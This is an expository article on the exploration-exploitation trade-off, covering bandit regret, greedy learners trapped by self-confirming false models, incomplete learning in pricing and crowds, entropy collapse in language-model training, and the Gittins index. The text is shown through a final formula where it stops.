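# Exploration, exploitation and how rewards can stop an agent from learning

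## Bandits, rewards, world models and what it means to stop learning

Any agent that learns about its options by using them faces a trade-off between exploration and exploitation. Exploration means acting to gain information, even if another action looks better now. Exploitation means taking the action that looks best on current beliefs. A doctor who always prescribes the treatment with the best record so far learns little about the others, but continuing to try them all means giving some patients a treatment that the evidence already counts against. Medical trials prompted early mathematical work on the problem in the 1930s, and economists, control engineers and computer scientists have since encountered it in pricing, machine control and machine learning.

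What an agent is rewarded for affects how it balances exploration and exploitation. Some rewards lead it to form a false picture of the world and stop testing it, while others keep it chasing change or noise without ever settling. An example with two slot machines introduces many of the terms needed to tell these failures apart.

### Two slot machines

The multi-armed bandit is named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". Foster and Rakhlin's *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) treats it as the simplest setting in which collecting informative data competes with earning high reward. In the basic version, which Slivkins's *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) sets out, a learner picks one of K options, called arms, in each of T rounds and sees only that arm's reward. The problem is stationary, meaning that the reward probabilities do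 not change over time.

Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, arm B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and both otherwise give 0. A learner that isn't given these probabilities tries each arm once. With probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, A's average reward is then 1 and B's is 0. A greedy learner, which always takes the action its current model ranks first, now plays only A. A's average drifts down towards 0.5 but can never reach 0, because it includes one success, and B's average stays at 0 because the learner never plays B again. The probability that a greedy learner plays the worse arm forever is therefore at least 0.15.

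Regret measures the damage. It is the reward lost, summed over time, compared with always taking the best available arm:

R(T) = μ\*·T − Σ μ(aₜ)

Here μ\* is the mean reward of the best arm, and μ(aₜ) is the mean reward of the arm chosen in round t. The stuck learner loses 0.2 per round on average, or about 2,000 over 10,000 rounds. Its regret is linear because the average loss per round never shrinks.

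Two simple rules force some exploration. Explore-then-commit tries every arm N times and then plays the arm with the best average for the rest of the T rounds. With two arms, exploring adds at most N to the regret, but the error in the averages shrinks only like √(log T / N) and may add to the regret in every later round. Slivkins balances these two sources of regret and finds that N should grow roughly as T^(2/3), and that the regret then grows at about the same rate. This growth is sublinear, so the average regret per round shrinks toward zero.

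The epsilon-greedy rule spreads exploration across all rounds. In each round the learner picks an arm at random with probability ε, and otherwise takes the arm that looks best so far. With two arms and ε fixed at 0.1, the learner still picks the worse arm in 5% of rounds even after it has ranked them correctly, which in the example lowers the expected reward by 0.01 per round indefinitely. The usual solution is to shrink ε over time. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives a schedule in which ε falls in proportion to 1/t and regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. However, setting this schedule requires a number safely below the gap between the best arm and the runner-up, and that gap is part of what the learner is trying to find out.

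### Problems with many steps

Pulling a bandit's arm changes what the learner knows but not the machines. Most actions also change the agent's situation. Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning from reward, describes such problems as Markov decision processes. At each step, the agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to the next state. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action. A bandit is the special case with a single state.

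When rewards arrive at different times, a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the later ones count. A reward that comes k steps after the current one is multiplied by γ^k. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away and is worth 0.86 when γ is 0.99. It also describes a short corridor where the only reward, also 1, comes from entering the bottom cell. If an agent is two steps from that cell and γ = 0.9, a step towards it is worth 0.9 and a step away about 0.73, so the agent heads straight there. With γ = 0, both steps are worth nothing because neither brings an immediate reward. With γ = 1, both are worth 1 because the agent can step away and still reach the cell later. The discount factor matters for exploration because the benefits of information come later, if at all, so an agent that discounts heavily has less reason to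 seek it.

A policy is the rule, often a probability distribution, by which the agent picks actions. A world model is the agent's beliefs about what follows from each action. For the slot machines it can be a table of two averages, and for a robot it may be a neural network that predicts the next camera image. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) says that an agent with a world model has partly internalised the dynamics of its environment, so it can simulate sequences of events before acting. The tutorial uses "trajectory" only for what happens in the real environment and "rollout" for what the model simulates. The agent can find a better plan through rollouts, but only trajectories can reveal that its model is wrong about the world, and the policy determines which trajectories occur.

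### Entropy and the two kinds of uncertainty

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

A policy that picks between two actions with equal probability has an entropy of 0.69 (using natural logarithms). The entropy falls to 0.33 when the probabilities are 90% and 10%, to 0.06 when they are 99% and 1%, and to zero when one action is certain. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) applies the same formula to a language model, using the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. When entropy is low, the model concentrates on a few continuations and samples fewer different lines of reasoning.

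Entropy can also measure uncertainty about the world, which more data may or may not reduce. The next toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 no matter how many tosses an agent has seen. This uncertainty is called irreducible, or aleatoric. More data does reduce uncertainty about whether the coin is fair, so that uncertainty is called reducible, or epistemic. If half the tosses are heads, the standard error of the estimated chance of heads falls from about 0.16 after 10 tosses to about 0.016 after 1,000. An agent gains by exploring only where reducible uncertainty remains, but the two kinds can look alike to the agent because both lead to wrong predictions.

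### Where the reward comes from

The designer's reward defines the task and also steers exploration. If a football-playing agent earns reward only for winning, nearly everything it tries at first returns zero, so it can't tell which actions bring it closer to winning. The designer may then add a reward for touching the ball, but Murphy points out that the agent might learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win.

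Intrinsic reward comes from the agent's own state of knowledge, such as its surprise at what it sees, and not from success at the task. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) writes the total as

rₜ = rₜᵉ + β rₜⁱ

where rₜᵉ is the reward from the environment, rₜⁱ the intrinsic reward and β the weight on it. An agent that maximises this sum is, strictly, solving a different problem from the one its designer posed. If the intrinsic part fades as the agent learns, the original problem comes back. If it persists, it may pull the final policy away from the best one, as *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns.

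A bonus inside the algorithm changes how the learner ranks its options but not the reward itself. The standard example is the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which adds a bonus such as c/√n to each arm's average reward, where n is the number of times the arm has been tried and c sets the strength of the bonus. With c = 1, an arm with average 0.5 after 4 trials scores 1.0, while an arm with average 0.7 after 100 trials scores 0.8. The learner therefore tries the arm it knows less about, but regret still depends only on the arms' actual rewards.

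In practice the last two differ little. Designers also use 1/√n as an intrinsic reward, where n is the number of visits to a state, and "exploration bonus" can mean an amount added to either an action's estimated value or its reward because little is known about the action.

### How learning stops

An agent can keep acting, and even keep updating its beliefs, after it has stopped gathering data that could contradict its model. The greedy learner stuck on arm A keeps refining its estimate for A, but its estimate for B stays at 0 because it never plays B. The trap is harder to see when the choice is continuous. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) studies an agent that chooses a number x, observes y = α + βx plus noise, and learns the intercept α and the slope β by Bayes' rule. In one example, a firm moves its advertising effort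 by x and earns y − x²/2, where y is its sales. Let the true intercept and slope both be 10, so that the best choice is x = 10 and the average profit is 60. Suppose the firm instead believes that the intercept is 34 and the slope is 6. It then chooses x = 6 and predicts average sales of 34 + 36 = 70, which matches the true average of 10 + 60 = 70. The firm earns an average of 52 a period instead of 60, but has no reason to doubt its belief because its sales match its prediction.

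An agent can arrive at such a belief through its own choices. The firm can learn the slope only when x varies, and choosing an x equal to the average of its past choices teaches it nothing more about the slope. As its beliefs settle, its choices settle too, and they stop producing useful evidence. Kaji and colleagues prove that, for almost every true value that meets their conditions, an agent whose choices respond smoothly to its beliefs ends up with a wrong slope. Their proof covers agents that consider only the current payoff. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) shows that also weighing future payoffs does not help enough. Near a firm belief, a small experiment sacrifices little payoff, but the information it provides is worth little too, and at any fixed discount factor below 1 the agent stops varying x enough to learn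 the slope. Both results assume a stable linear world in which all evidence comes from the agent's own choices, and outside evidence could change the conclusion. For learners that choose among arms, *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) calls a false model of this self-confirming kind a decoy.

Learning can also stall while useful data keep coming in, because old data outweigh them. Suppose an arm gives no reward in its first 100 trials and then a reward of 1 every time. Its average takes 100 more trials to reach 0.5, and a learner that rarely samples the arm may need thousands of rounds to complete them. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (Mendelson and Tadmor, 2025) calls this slowness belief inertia. More data would eventually correct the average, but the run may end before then.

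With language models, the training signal itself can stop learning. In one common form of training, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, a program marks each one right (1) or wrong (0), and the update depends on how each mark compares with the group average. If six of eight answers are right, the average is 0.75, so the right answers are 0.25 above it and the wrong ones 0.75 below. If all eight are right, every difference, or "advantage", is zero. *DAPO* (2025) points out that a zero advantage gives a zero gradient, so the question no longer changes the model. Eight wrong answers have the same effect, which is worse because the model still has plenty to learn. A model that answers a question correctly half the time gets eight identical marks in under 1% of groups, while one that is correct 99% of the time gets them in about 92%.

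A narrow policy makes identical marks more likely. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) uses the term "entropy collapse" for a large fall in a model's entropy to a markedly low level during training. Entropy normally falls somewhat in any training that converges, so low entropy alone does not prove that learning stopped too early. Learning can also stop too early while entropy is high, because eight differently worded answers with the same mark still give the model nothing to learn from.

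### How learning becomes unstable

Too much exploration also causes problems. The simplest is endless checking, as when the epsilon-greedy learner loses 0.01 of reward a round by re-testing an arm it has already ranked correctly. Over a million rounds it loses 10,000 for information it no longer needs. A language model's policy can also become too random, so that noise overwhelms the updates and training becomes unstable and inefficient. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) calls this entropy explosion and argues that methods aimed only at entropy collapse don't solve it. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about such training, Verma (2026) reports a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30 and lists two later versions under the heading "entropy-explosion trap".

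Attraction to noise has a different cause. The agent treats irreducible uncertainty as if it were reducible. If it earns reward for being surprised, it can get that reward indefinitely from anything irreducibly random. The standard example is a television showing static.

An agent can also lose what it has already learned, and one remedy for belief inertia can cause this instability. The remedy is to keep only the most recent observations, in a sliding window, so that old data cannot outweigh new. But if the world never changes, the discarded data were still good, and the learner has to keep sampling inferior arms to rebuild its confidence. Mendelson and Tadmor prove that this repeated forgetting reduces performance in such a world.

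### When stopping is right

A learner can be right to stop exploring. Slivkins describes a rule for two arms that alternates between them and puts a margin of √(2 log T / n) around each arm's average reward, where T is the total number of rounds and n is the number of times that arm has been tried. When the top of one arm's range falls below the bottom of the other's, the learner drops the worse arm for good, since more exploration would almost certainly be wasted. For the arms that pay 0.5 and 0.7, over 10,000 rounds, this takes around 1,840 trials of each arm if the averages are near their true values. The learner loses about 370 in reward by trying the worse arm, compared with the 2,000 that the stuck greedy learner loses.

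The model only has to be good enough for the choice at hand. If the arms differed by 0.001, the same rule would need more than 70 million trials of each to tell them apart. Playing the worse arm for all 10,000 rounds would reduce the expected total reward by only 10, so it would be sensible never to find out which is better. The advertising firm's error is much larger, because it gives up 8 of a possible 60 in every period for as long as it operates.

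All of this arithmetic assumes that the world doesn't change. A learner that has permanently dropped an arm collects no more data on it, so the learner won't notice if that arm later becomes the better one.

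## A learner that always takes the best-looking option

Suppose two arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, and 0 otherwise, and a greedy learner tries each of them once. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the better arm gives 0 and the worse arm gives 1. As in the earlier example, the learner then plays the worse arm forever. Over 10,000 rounds, it gets about 1,000 less reward than it would from the better arm, so this case adds 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 to the expected regret.

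The learner can also get stuck on the worse arm more slowly. If both first trials give 0, which also has probability 0.2, the learner picks at random until one arm gives a 1 and then stays with that arm. The worse arm gives the first 1 with probability 0.5 / 1.1 = 0.45, which adds another 0.09 to the probability of getting stuck on it. If both first trials give 1, the learner may switch back and forth for a while as the averages fall, and it settles on the worse arm somewhat less than half the time. In total, the learner ends up on the worse arm with a probability between 0.29 and 0.44.

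Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, give a general rule for which arm the greedy learner settles on. If every reward that each arm would ever give is listed in advance, we can find the lowest value that each arm's running average reaches. Ties aside, the learner settles for good on the arm whose lowest value is highest. Running averages vary most when they contain few observations, so a run of low early rewards can matter more than an arm's long-run quality.

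More trials at the start reduce the risk but don't remove it. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) proves that, for any fixed number of initial trials, there is a bandit problem in which a learner that is greedy afterwards has linear regret. The risk also falls more slowly than the example suggests. With 25 initial trials of each arm, the chance that the better arm gives only zeros is 0.4²⁵, or about one in nine billion. But the learner can also get stuck when the better arm looks only slightly worse than the other, because it then stops sampling the better arm and may never correct the mistake. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proves that with N initial trials per arm, the probability of getting stuck is at least a constant times 1/√N, provided that the gap between the arms is small compared with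 1/√N. Quadrupling the number of initial trials therefore only halves this lower bound.

### False models that fit the data

In these examples, one arm's rewards carry no information about the other's. In many real problems, the rewards of different options are related. For instance, a shop's sales at one price help predict its sales at a slightly higher price. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* studies when this kind of structure lets a greedy learner succeed.

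In its basic model, a reward function f gives the mean reward f(a) of every arm a. The learner knows a finite list F of candidate reward functions, and one of them, f\*, is true. Each reward is the true mean of the chosen arm plus normally distributed noise with variance 1. After some initial trials, the learner picks the candidate that best fits all its data by least squares:

fₜ = argmin over f in F of Σ (f(aₛ) − rₛ)²

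Here aₛ and rₛ are the arm and reward in round s, and the sum runs over all earlier rounds. The learner then plays the arm that fₜ ranks first.

A decoy is a candidate f_dec whose favourite arm, a_dec, satisfies

f_dec(a_dec) = f\*(a_dec) < f\*(a\*)

where a\* is the truly best arm. The decoy is exactly right about the arm it recommends and wrong about at least one better arm. Suppose that arm A truly pays 0.6 on average and arm B pays 0.5, and that the only other candidate on the list has A paying 0.4 and B paying 0.5. This false candidate is a decoy, with B as its favourite arm.

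Both candidates predict the same reward for B, so only rewards from A can distinguish them. If A's average falls below 0.5, the decoy fits better and the learner moves to B. Every reward from B then adds the same squared error to both candidates, so the decoy always remains the better fit. With one initial trial of each arm, the learner moves to B immediately with probability 0.46, because the noise is much larger than the difference between the candidates. A learner that starts on A switches permanently the first time A's average falls below 0.5. In the long run, it ends up on B about 87% of the time.

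Like the advertising firm with the wrong slope, the stuck learner sees its predictions confirmed. B's average approaches the 0.5 that the model predicts, and the learner no longer plays the arm that the model is wrong about.

### When a greedy learner escapes

If the decoy is replaced with a candidate in which A's mean reward is 0.5 and B's is 0.6, the two means sum to 1.1 in both candidates. Each reward from B is then also evidence about A. If B's average reward settles near 0.5, only the true candidate fits, and in that candidate A has the higher mean.

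Slivkins, Xu and Zuo call the property that allows this escape self-identifiability. A suboptimal arm is self-identifiable if its true mean reward is enough to show that it is suboptimal, meaning that every candidate that gives the arm this mean ranks some other arm higher. A problem is self-identifiable if all of its suboptimal arms are, which is the same as having no decoys. This is because a suboptimal arm is not self-identifiable exactly when some candidate gives it the correct mean and still ranks it first, and a decoy is a candidate of this kind.

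Their main theorem shows that this property decides the greedy learner's fate. Let K be the number of arms, T₀ the number of initial rounds, and Γ the smallest nonzero difference between f\* and any other candidate on any arm. If the problem has no decoy, the expected regret after t rounds is at most

T₀ + (K/Γ)² · O(log t)

where O(log t) means at most a constant times log t. If the problem has a decoy and the learner starts with one trial of each arm, then with some probability p > 0 it plays the decoy's arm in every later round. Its expected regret is then at least

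(t − T₀) · p · (f\*(a\*) − f\*(a_dec))

which grows linearly.

To prove the first half, suppose the learner has played a suboptimal arm so often that the arm's average reward is very close to its true mean. Any candidate that gives this arm a different mean now fits the data badly, so least squares rejects it. The remaining candidates give the arm its true mean, and by self-identifiability they all rank another arm higher, so the learner stops choosing the suboptimal arm.

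The second half combines two independent events, each with positive probability. One is that the initial trial of every other arm lands close to what the decoy predicts, and the other is that the average of the decoy's arm stays close to its true mean in every round after the initial trials. When both occur, the decoy's arm looks best forever.

The theorem separates problems in which a greedy learner can get stuck from those in which it can't, but its numerical bounds are loose. Its lower bound on p is e^(−O(K/Γ²)), with Γ now measured from the decoy. In the example with A and B, K/Γ² is 2/0.2² = 50. If the hidden constant were 1, the bound would be about 2 × 10⁻²², while the actual probability of playing B in every round after the initial trials is 0.46. The guarantee of success can be just as loose. With 10 arms and Γ = 0.01, the factor in front of the logarithm is a million, so a learner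 could lose reward for a very long time before the guarantee became informative.

### How common decoys are

Decoys are easy to construct in many standard problems. Suppose each arm has two features, both either 1 or −1, and the mean reward is a weighted sum of them. With true weights of 0.6 and 0.2, the best arm is (1, 1), with a mean reward of 0.8, while (1, −1) has a mean reward of 0.4. A learner that believes the weights are 0.2 and −0.2 ranks (1, −1) first and correctly expects 0.4 from it. In another problem, the reward peaks at 0.8 when the learner chooses 0.6 and falls by the square of the distance from there. A false reward curve of the same shape that peaks at 0.79 when the learner chooses 0.5 is a decoy, because the true reward at 0.5 is also 0.79.

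Slivkins, Xu and Zuo prove that almost every problem has a decoy when rewards are linear or polynomial, and also when the learner knows only that similar arms have similar rewards. The proofs use versions of these problems with finitely many arms and candidates. The researchers also extend part of the theory to infinite lists of candidates, where the learner may keep changing its model forever and still choose the same inferior arm each time.

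Greedy learning does better when circumstances vary. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees some information, called the context, before each choice. Suppose a shop recommends one product a day, and expected sales are a weighted sum of the product's discount and its novelty. If the assortment varies enough, any fixed way of choosing recommendations will sometimes pick a product with a large discount and little novelty, and sometimes the reverse. The shop can then learn both weights from its sales without experimenting on purpose. The formal condition is that each arm's features vary independently of the other arms' and cover every dimension of the problem. If one feature appears only in a single arm that the learner avoids, a decoy can still exist. Varied contexts also help little when the only link between contexts is that similar ones have similar rewards, because the learner can then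 infer little about distant contexts from the ones it has seen.

### Why success may say little about the learner

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo argue that a greedy learner succeeds because the problem is easy rather than because the learner chooses especially well. They consider any algorithm that never plays an arm once the data have established, with high confidence, the arm's exact mean and that it is suboptimal. This is a weak requirement, since playing such an arm brings neither new information nor the best reward. In a self-identifiable problem, every algorithm that meets this requirement has sublinear regret, because even one that chooses poorly among the other arms would eventually rule out all the bad ones.

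The argument concerns a fixed problem and an unlimited number of rounds. Greedy learning can also do well when there are very many good arms, for a different reason. Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet (2021), in *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits*, bound its regret over T rounds by

T · exp(−N_ε ε²/2) + 3εT + 6K/ε + Σ Δₖ

for every ε > 0. Here N_ε is the number of arms within ε of the best, and Δₖ is the gap between arm k and the best arm. The first term covers the risk that all the good arms disappoint early on, and it shrinks quickly as their number grows. The second is the price of settling for an arm slightly below the best, and the other two come from trying and discarding bad arms.

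If the arms' means are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the learner can draw a random subset of about T^(3/5) (log T)^(2/5) arms, or about 610 for T = 10,000 rounds, and be greedy among them. Its regret then grows no faster than T^(4/5) (log T)^(1/5), which is sublinear. An unlucky start may still make the learner abandon the best arm, but with so many arms another one is usually almost as good. This is consistent with the theorem about decoys because the number of arms here grows with the length of the run. With a fixed set of unrelated arms, the expected regret eventually becomes linear again, even if the loss per round is tiny.

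A short run also favours greedy learning, because exploration has less time to improve later choices. Zhou and colleagues study a learner that ranks arms by (S + α)/(N + β), where S is an arm's number of successes, N is its number of trials, and α and β are imaginary successes and trials added at the start. In the example with success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, setting α = 5 and β = 0 makes the learner need much more evidence before it abandons an arm. By the paper's approximation, it then has about a 0.8% chance of settling on the worse arm, and its expected regret over 10,000 rounds is no more than about 13. With well-chosen settings, such learners matched or beat leading exploration methods in the paper's simulations. Over ten million rounds, however, the expected regret with α = 5 and β = 0 would be more than 7,000, because the small chance of a permanent mistake adds to it every round.

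### Pricing and control

Researchers in control and pricing found the problem decades before a general theory of decoys existed. In 1982, Lai and Robbins showed that a controller can fail to learn when it repeatedly estimates how a system responds to its inputs and then acts as if the estimates were correct. Den Boer and Zwart proved a similar result in 2014 for a seller who estimates a linear demand curve and always charges the price that looks most profitable. Economists and operations researchers call this incomplete learning. Banihashem and colleagues point out that these early results show that the probability of failure is positive but not how large it is, and that they cover a learner with only one or two initial observations.

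Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, consider a seller who doesn't know which of two demand models is correct. The seller offers each customer in turn a price, sees whether they buy, and uses Bayes' rule to update the odds between the models. A myopic seller considers only the current sale, so any learning is a by-product of pricing.

A seller who always charges the price with the highest expected revenue can stop learning completely. Suppose that at a price x near 1 a customer buys with probability 0.8 − 0.3x under one model and 1.2 − 0.7x under the other. A seller who considers the models equally likely expects a purchase probability of 1 − 0.5x, and the expected revenue x(1 − 0.5x) is highest at x = 1. At that price both models predict a sale exactly half the time, so sales and refusals can't change the seller's belief. The seller charges 1 forever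 and earns an average of 0.50 per customer. If the first model is true, a price of 1.33 would earn 0.53. A seller who initially considered one model more likely would choose a different price and learn something, but the information from each customer would shrink toward zero if the seller's beliefs approached equal odds.

Electricity companies face a similar problem when they pay customers to use less power when demand is high. *Risk-Sensitive Learning and Pricing for Demand Response* (2016) explains that a myopic company treats each estimate of its customers' response as correct and ignores how today's price affects what it can learn tomorrow. In simulations from *An Online Learning Approach to Buying and Selling Demand Response* (2017), the myopic price quickly settled at a wrong value and regret grew linearly. When the company added small random changes to its prices, its estimates converged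 to the true values. The company loses some revenue in each period by doing this, because it deliberately offers prices slightly different from the one that looks best.

Without such a rule, a price that responds smoothly to each new sale still varies too little, as the advertising firm's choices did. Kaji and colleagues trace this to how the difference between the seller's next price and the average of its past prices shrinks. When the seller is close to the truth, each new observation multiplies this difference by roughly 1 + cε, where ε is random noise with mean zero and c is small. The multiplier averages 1, but repeated multiplication still tends to shrink the difference. For example, multipliers of 1.5 and 0.5 average 1, but applying both leaves 0.75 of the original difference. The price therefore settles before the seller has learned how demand responds to it. The direction of the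 final error depends on chance, so two sellers with the same prior beliefs, facing the same true demand, can end up with opposite errors.

### Crowds that behave like one greedy learner

A group of people can get stuck in the same way, even if each of them chooses only once. Suppose customers of an online platform arrive one at a time, read all earlier reviews, buy the product with the better average and leave a review. Each customer acts sensibly, since trying the other product would mostly benefit later customers. Together they behave exactly like a greedy learner, and Banihashem and colleagues prove that, with positive probability, every customer buys the worse product.

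The result holds even if people don't follow averages exactly. Suppose customers may value a product at anything within √(η/n) of its average rating, where n is its number of reviews and η measures how far they may stray from the average. As long as there are enough initial reviews and the products' true means aren't too close to 0 or 1, the probability of failure is at least about e^(−O(η)). Optimists, who use the top of this range, explore more because they in effect follow the UCB rule. But their regret is sublinear only if η keeps growing with the number of customers. If η is a large enough multiple of the logarithm of that number, regret is logarithmic too, the best any reliable algorithm can achieve. Pessimism doesn't help, because pessimists avoid the products they know least about.

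A few optimists can do much of the exploring for everyone. If they make up a fraction q of the customers, regret is at most of the order of

T · e^(−Ω(η)) + η/q

where T is the number of customers and Ω(η) means at least a constant times η. If the optimists' share falls from 100% to 5%, the second term becomes 20 times as large, but it doesn't grow with T. The first term does, though with a coefficient that falls exponentially as η rises.

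Customers who make several choices have a reason to explore, since they can use what they learn. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, ask whether this incentive is enough. In their model, each person makes m choices in a row, sees everything that earlier people did, and follows the plan that is best for those m choices. The person might be trying several prompts with an AI system, or buying the same kind of product a few times. People may also skip a turn, and each choice they do make carries a small penalty.

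Learning still fails with positive probability for any fixed m, and regret averaged over people's prior beliefs grows linearly. The proof uses a point at which an option's record is so poor that even m − 1 successes in a row would not make it look better than its rival. Suppose the rival has a long record with a success rate of 0.6, and people initially consider every success rate equally likely for the new option. If the new option starts with k failures, m − 1 successes would then raise its expected success rate to m/(m + 1 + k). With m = 3, two failures are enough to rule it out, because 3/6 is below 0.6. If its true success rate is 0.7, its first two trials both fail with probability 0.3² = 0.09. With m = 10, ruling it out takes six failures, and the first six trials all fail with probability 0.3⁶, or about 0.0007.

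Longer episodes therefore make this kind of failure much rarer. The paper's general lower bound on the probability of failure also falls exponentially with m, but how the true probability depends on m is still an open question. The paper also identifies cases in which the crowd does learn. If people care only about their best result, cannot skip turns and break ties at random, then anyone who succeeds immediately has no reason to prefer one option over another in the remaining turns. These people sometimes choose the neglected option, which gives later people evidence that a greedy crowd would otherwise lack.

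## One choice scored two ways: discounted reward and long-run regret

A greedy learner gets stuck because it ignores what it could learn from a trial. An agent that values information correctly can also stop learning permanently, depending on how it adds up its rewards.

Suppose one arm gives a reward of 0.72 every round. The other gives 1 with an unknown probability θ and 0 otherwise, and the agent considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The agent therefore expects an average reward of 0.5 from the second arm, but sees a 28% chance that it is better than the first.

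Chakravorty and Mahajan (2014), in *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation*, distinguish two traditions for scoring such choices. In Bellman's, the goal is to maximise expected discounted reward over an unlimited run. In Robbins's, the goal is to minimise the growth rate of regret, which is not discounted, so a loss in round 10,000 counts as much as a loss in round 1.

The unknown arm has a 0.28 chance of being better than the known one, and if it is, it is better by 0.14 on average, so knowing θ would be worth about 0.28 × 0.14 = 0.039 per round. With a discount factor of 0.9, all later rounds together count as much as nine present ones, so even learning θ immediately would be worth only about 0.35. One trial gives up 0.72 − 0.5 = 0.22 in expected reward and reveals much less than the exact value of θ. Even after a success, the agent's estimate of θ is only 2/3, which is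 still below 0.72. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later rounds count as much as 99 present ones, and learning θ immediately would be worth about 3.9.

### The Gittins index

In 1974, Gittins and Jones showed how to weigh these costs and benefits exactly. Their method gives each arm a number, the Gittins index, that depends only on the discount factor and on what the agent believes about that arm. The index is the guaranteed payment per round that would make the agent indifferent between taking the payment forever and playing the arm at least once more, with the right to switch to the payment at any later time. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) describes the general idea as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one.

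The index also has a formula:

G = max over stopping rules of E[discounted reward until stopping] / E[discounted rounds until stopping]

One simple stopping rule for the unknown arm is to play until the first failure. The probability that the first t trials all succeed is 1/(t + 1). With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected discounted number of rounds is 2.56 and the expected discounted reward is 1.73, a ratio of 0.68. The best rule does slightly better because it tolerates some failures, such as one that follows two successes. Weber's *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem* lists the unknown arm's index as 0.7029.

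This is less than 0.72, so the agent takes the sure arm. Doing so teaches it nothing about the other arm, so it starts the next round with the same beliefs and makes the same choice. It never tries the other arm, which has a 28% chance of being better.

*Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) includes a table in which the untested arm has an index of 0.8699 when the discount factor is 0.99. This more patient agent tries the unknown arm. But if the first trial fails, the index drops to 0.7005, and the agent returns to the sure arm forever. If θ is 0.8, this happens with probability 0.2. The agent can also give up later, for example after one success and two failures. Based on the sequences that the table covers, the total probability of abandoning the better arm is at least 28%.

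The index favours arms the agent knows less about. At the same discount factor, a treatment with one success and two failures has an index of 0.673, while one with five successes and five failures has an index of 0.650. The agent therefore chooses the first treatment, although its estimated success rate is lower (0.4 versus 0.5).

### Why playing the highest index is optimal

Weber explains the proof with a gambler who pays a fee for each play. If only one arm is available, the highest fee the gambler would accept is that arm's index. When bad results push the index below the current fee, the casino lowers the fee to the index, so that it is just worthwhile to continue. Otherwise the fee stays the same, so it never rises. Each arm's fees depend only on its own results. The gambler cannot expect a profit from any arm, so however the gambler switches between arms, the expected discounted rewards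 cannot exceed the expected discounted fees.

Always playing the arm with the highest fee maximizes the discounted total of fees, because the largest fees come first. In Weber's example, one arm's fees are 10, 10, 9, 5, 5, 3 and another's are 20, 15, 7, 4, 2, 2, so the combined sequence begins 20, 15, 10, 10, 9, 7. This policy also breaks even, because the gambler never leaves an arm while its index is above its fee. Its expected rewards therefore equal that maximum total, which no other policy can exceed.

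The result reduces the computation needed to find the best policy. By Villar and colleagues' formulas, a trial with three treatments and a horizon of 100 patients takes about 1.1 billion calculations if all treatments are considered jointly, while a table of indices takes about 4,900, however many treatments there are.

Looking only one step ahead would not give the same policy. Scully and Terenin use an example in which the agent already has a prize of 10 and can pay 1 to open either of two boxes. The first contains 14 with probability 1/2 and the second 18 with probability 1/5; otherwise they are empty. The agent may keep only one prize. Opening the first box and then stopping brings an expected gain of 4/2 − 1 = 1, compared with 8/5 − 1 = 0.6 for the second. But the second box has the higher index, 13 compared with 12, and the agent does better to start with the second box and open the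 other only if the second is empty. This gives an expected total of 11.4, while the reverse order gives 11.3.

The theorem holds only if the arms are independent and an arm does not change while the agent plays another. It also does not hold when there is a fixed deadline, because the value of a trial then depends on how many rounds remain. Villar and colleagues calculate a modified index for this case, without discounting. For an untested arm, the index is 0.81 with 40 rounds left and 0.5 in the last round, when information is no longer useful. An agent offered a guaranteed 0.72 would therefore try the untested arm with 40 rounds left but not in the last round.

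### Optimal agents that settle on the wrong arm

*A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) showed that an agent with two unknown arms can follow the optimal discounted policy and still settle on the worse arm with positive probability. *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* (Brezzi and Lai, 2000) gave a simple proof of this result for a wider class of discounted bandits.

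Weber's table shows how this can happen. With a discount factor of 0.9, two early failures and no successes reduce an arm's index to 0.38. If the other arm's index never falls that low, the agent never goes back. This has a positive probability even when the abandoned arm's true success rate is 0.6 and the other arm's is 0.5. The agent is still reasoning correctly, because trying the abandoned arm again would lower the expected discounted reward.

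This result requires discounting. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) cites Kelly's 1981 proof that the undiscounted form of the Gittins rule leads to complete learning.

The conflict is even stronger for the advertising firm. Under Kaji and colleagues' conditions, any strategy that might let the firm learn the true slope is suboptimal, so a rational firm may choose a strategy that it knows will leave it with a wrong model.

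Greater patience still reduces the damage. Fudenberg and He (2026), in *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments*, measure the average loss per round as

(1 − γ) · E[Σ γᵗ · lossₜ]

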